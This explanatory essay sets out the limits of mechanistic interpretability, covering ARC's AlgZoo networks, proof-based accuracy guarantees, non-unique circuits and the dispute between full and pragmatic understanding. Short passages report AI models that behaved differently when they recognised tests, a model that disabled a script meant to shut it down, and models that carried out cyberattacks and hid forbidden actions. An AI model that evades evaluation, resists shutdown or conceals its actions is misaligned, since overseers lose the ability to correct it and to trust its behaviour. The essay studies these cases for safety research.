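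An agent's claims about its actions are easier to check than its claims about its reasons, because the harness logs the actions separately. If a model writes that it ran the tests and they all passed, a person can look in the log for the tool call and its result. If it writes that it chose one repair over another because the code would be simpler to maintain, the log shows which repair it made but not why.

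## What inspection cannot settle

If researchers can't explain why a model chose one repair over another, they may lack the right tool. But some gaps would remain even with perfect tools, because several explanations fit the same network, or because the shortest correct explanation is too long for a person to follow. Researchers often can't tell which of these problems they face, even in a network small enough to print on one page.

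### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks it had trained on simple tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers have also put a lot of work into one with 432 weights, but they don't fully understand it.

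ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the right answer is the fourth position. The network reads one number at a time and updates a short list of activations h:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

Here x_t is the next number, the two W's are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, a third table turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

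For lists of two numbers, ARC wrote a perfect network by hand, with two neurons and ten weights that are all 1 or −1. At the end, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The second neuron does the same with the numbers swapped. For 3 followed by 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, the positions score −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the 1. The trained network of the same size works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy and it makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000.

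ARC's standard for an explanation is a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from the weights instead of measured on examples. In the trained ten-weight network, the difference between the two scores is a function with six flat pieces. For four of them, knowing which of two coefficients is larger is enough. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

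ARC judges whether an estimate amounts to full understanding by counting, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to chance. A check that had an even chance of coming out the other way counts as one bit. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four pieces adds 4, and the two close matches add 11 each, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find these weights. ARC thinks 40 bits of selection is plausible for this network.

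This standard rules out explanations that just check every case. The number of flat pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list and would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-weight network, which handles lists of three, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC could describe five of the neurons. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track the maximum with one recent number left out. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99 percent of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. Most of the trained network's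 other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to the handmade design.

It also could not estimate the network's accuracy from the weights as well as random testing can. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC would consider matching random testing a major breakthrough.

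Other people have since described more of this network. One found that four neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the activations trace a spiral as the network processes the list, and that the output weights turn the angle into a position. A smaller correction depends on which of the two largest numbers came first. But removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so a partial list of neurons can't explain that accuracy. These descriptions also come largely from watching the network run, while ARC's standard requires deducing them from the weights.

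These results don't show that the 432-weight network can't be explained. ARC's standard is also much stricter than most people need, since someone who understands the five neurons can already describe much of what the network tracks. ARC replies that large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who claims to understand such a model fully would also have to understand how it does this. That is a fair demand on people who promise full understanding, but it doesn't count against more modest claims.

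### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

In their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues sought to prove a model's accuracy instead of estimating it. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million lists. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works.

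A shorter proof relies on how the network works. The network's attention is stronger on larger numbers, and later weights copy the number that received the most attention. A person can group the lists by their two largest values, which gives only 2,080 groups. If the network gets the hardest list in a group right, the proof can count the whole group as right. But if the network gets that list wrong, the proof can't count any of the group, even if the network is correct on 99 percent of it. The shorter proof therefore guarantees a lower accuracy than the network has.

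Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies for guaranteeing accuracy on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. This makes proof length a useful measure of understanding that doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that fitted no pattern. If an explanation leaves 100 errors of 0.01 each in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1.0. In a network with many layers, these allowances accumulate until the guarantee is useless. ARC asks for an estimate instead of a guarantee partly to avoid this. An estimate can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel, but if they don't, it will be wrong without warning.

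### Several explanations of the same network

Even a complete search can leave more than one explanation standing. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. It has to report whether they differ, and it computes

output = ½·ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) + ½·ReLU(a − b) + ½·ReLU(b − a)

An output above 0.25 means "different". The four terms correspond to four neurons, and either the first two or the last two can do the job alone:

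| a, b | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair counts the ones and cancels the result if there are two. The last pair checks whether a is larger than b or b is larger than a. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could find either pair, and would describe a different algorithm depending on which one they found. Removing that pair would not disable the ability, because the other pair would remain.

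In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined every candidate explanation of small networks that compute functions like this one. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

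More evidence would separate many of these explanations. For the unusual input a = 2, b = 0, for example, the circuit made of the first pair of neurons gives 0 and the one made of the last pair gives 1. A description of all four neurons would also be better than a description of either pair. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict and control the network. But someone who wants to rule out other mechanisms needs more evidence than a single working circuit.

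Researchers often test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm by linking the algorithm's intermediate values to the network's activations, swapping in one of those values from another input, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm that performs the task if the link can be arbitrarily complicated, so passing is then no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

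The small network above shows why. Its four possible inputs produce four different lists of activations, so the link can be a lookup table. One researcher might claim that the network stores "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", and another that it stores a and b separately. To change "both are 1" from false to true, the first researcher can use a table to replace the network's activations with those for the input 1, 1. The second researcher can replace whole lists in the same way. Both tests succeed because the tables do the computation that each researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models with random weights implement an algorithm for identifying indirect objects, and got a perfect score even though those models can't do the task.

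The usual solution is to allow only simple links, such as a weighted sum of activations. A simple link can't compute much itself, but it will miss anything that the network stores in a more complicated form. It is unclear how much complexity to allow. If the link's complexity counted against the explanation, much as ARC counts surprises, a lookup table would at least score badly. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Sacramento, because the researchers used features recorded on another prompt and didn't fit a new link to produce the answer they wanted.

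### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if one circuit is the best explanation, finding it may take too long. A network with 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether a method could avoid searching them all in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). For many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, they proved that no method can be fast on every network unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Several kinds of approximate answer are just as hard to guarantee.

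These proofs rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network. They concern the worst case, which may be a network designed to be difficult. The smallest circuit might be much easier to find in networks produced by training. Computers routinely solve large scheduling problems from a class with the same kind of worst-case difficulty. A circuit can also be useful without being the smallest, and the proofs don't imply that people would fail to understand a circuit once they had it.

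Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions that can be answered quickly. For example, a researcher may want a circuit that still works and one neuron that it can't lose. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if the neurons are removed one by one, in any order, at some point removing a single neuron breaks the network. A researcher can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but at least one of its neurons is necessary for it to work.

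### When the parts don't predict the whole

Researchers usually test a network's parts one at a time, and this fails when the network has other parts that can replace the one being tested. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy the right name in sentences about two people, such as Anna and Tom. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying.

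Removing several parts at once would detect a backup, but even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has 487,344 possible groups of three. Researchers use what they know about the heads to choose which groups to test, so they may miss a combination they had no reason to suspect. In the lost chess puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, for instance, the look-ahead heads seemed to work correctly, and a later layer replaced their answer.

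This is partly a limit of current tools. Most combinations probably don't matter, and better methods could find the ones that do by reading the weights between parts. The limit is harder to overcome when the inputs are also unfamiliar, because a combination may matter only in a situation that no test has produced. The pairs in the example above agree on all four ordinary inputs but disagree when an input of 2 appears.

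Some knowledge also has no short description. A table of a million random yes-or-no answers almost certainly has none, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description even 11 bits shorter than the table itself. A network that has memorised such a table has learned nothing that a person could summarise. Real knowledge is more regular than this, but facts such as capitals, spellings and people's names contain a lot of detail that doesn't follow from anything else.

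People can use a long explanation without remembering it, as they use an encyclopedia without reading the whole book, and a computer could check millions of entries in an explanation that nobody has read in full. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of a table or prove how long that description is. People who fail to find a rule behind a network's choices, as Roycroft failed with the bishops and knight, may therefore never learn whether they missed one.

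### Explaining competence from training

Another approach is to ask why training produced a competent network, without describing each of its parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to physics, and they compare the study of circuits to biology.

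Simon and colleagues are optimistic mainly because nothing about training is hidden. People know the network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for changing the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. The obstacle is how these ingredients interact. Simon and colleagues therefore look for laws about averages, much as a physicist describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it.

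They also point to simplified networks that people can solve exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and the right answer is s times the input. If both weights start out small and equal, and u is their product, training in very small steps changes u at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it hardly changes. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is its starting value. If u₀ is 0.001, this takes 1.33 units of time when s is 3 and 3.45 when s is 1. A network that learned two such patterns separately would therefore seem to learn nothing at first, then learn the stronger pattern before the weaker one. The formula predicts this order without anyone inspecting the weights. A theory like this might one day explain why AlphaZero learned the value of material before king safety.

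Knowing the training data can also help explain failures, such as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network repeatedly switching between winning plans or KataGo misjudging ring-shaped groups of stones.

But this kind of explanation works best for what networks have in common. For example, different training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez, although the rules and training method were the same. A theory of averages might predict how often each preference appears, but to learn why a particular network prefers its move, someone would still have to look inside it. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory shouldn't try to describe everything, and they expect it to break down for many small or handmade networks. They hope it will give circuit research firmer foundations.

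### The dispute over full and partial understanding

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers disagree about whether to close the gap completely or to learn only what they need for a particular purpose.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend choosing a practical problem, finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards solving it, and trying the simplest methods first. They had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and concluded that they had learned little from reconstruction accuracy about what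 the autoencoders were good for.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers steered the model away from this recognition, it misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. They didn't need a full account of the model to do this, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler steering.

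The DeepMind team had a similar experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is good evidence that confusion explains the behaviour in that setting, though the method would be less reliable with a model that hid its reasons.

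Nanda once hoped for much more. Robert Wiblin says in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what use their theories would have. The post concedes that this might be true and that part of the field should work this way, but argues that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it, and that many stay on fruitless problems too long. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by Yogesh, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement. It also warns that a tool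 that puts a model's activations into words can invent the thoughts it is meant to detect. The DeepMind team has a similar worry about practice tasks, because a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would score perfectly on a bad test and miss real deception.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress them into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended starting from broad patterns in the activations rather than from individual parts. When DeepMind changed course, Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

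The argument against explaining a whole model at once is strong, but it applies less well to particular abilities. The circuits for quotation marks and for Dallas are small, even though the models that contain them are large. Explanations based on broad patterns still need detailed checks, since a direction that seems to represent honesty may instead represent something that occurs alongside honesty in the test examples.

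Anthropic's team also changed its priorities over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to concentrate on fully decomposing networks into understandable components, but now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Another is that models have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these actions. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent needs, and it isn't evidence that full understanding is impossible.

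ARC still wants to exploit all the structure in a network, but it has moved away from seeking explanations that people read. It hopes to develop an algorithm that automatically produces mechanistic estimates, and it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. Such estimates could help with very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random inputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An estimate from the weights might reveal the failure rate much sooner, even if nobody could follow the calculation well enough to learn why the model fails.

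Optimists reply that each discovery can help with the next. Researchers who have named a model's neurons can use those names to read its circuits, and what they learn from one network can speed up work on another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* supports this on a small scale, since the mechanism found in one box-pushing network turned up in four others. Cammarata, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in a 2025 essay that for decades most people had thought networks could not be understood, until Chris Olah and others began to examine their inner workings. He hoped the field would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

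The reply holds only if knowledge of single parts adds up faster than the combinations of parts multiply. AlgZoo offers an easy way to test this. If the condition holds, networks with a few hundred weights should soon become routine to explain, including ARC's 432-weight network. An optimist could argue that tiny networks are unusually hard to read because each neuron has to do several jobs, while a large model has room to keep those jobs separate. The DeepMind team also has doubts about toy networks, because their quirks may not carry over to the models people use. But even if a large model is easier to read neuron by neuron, it has many more neurons, and an account of what each one does would still have to predict what they do together.
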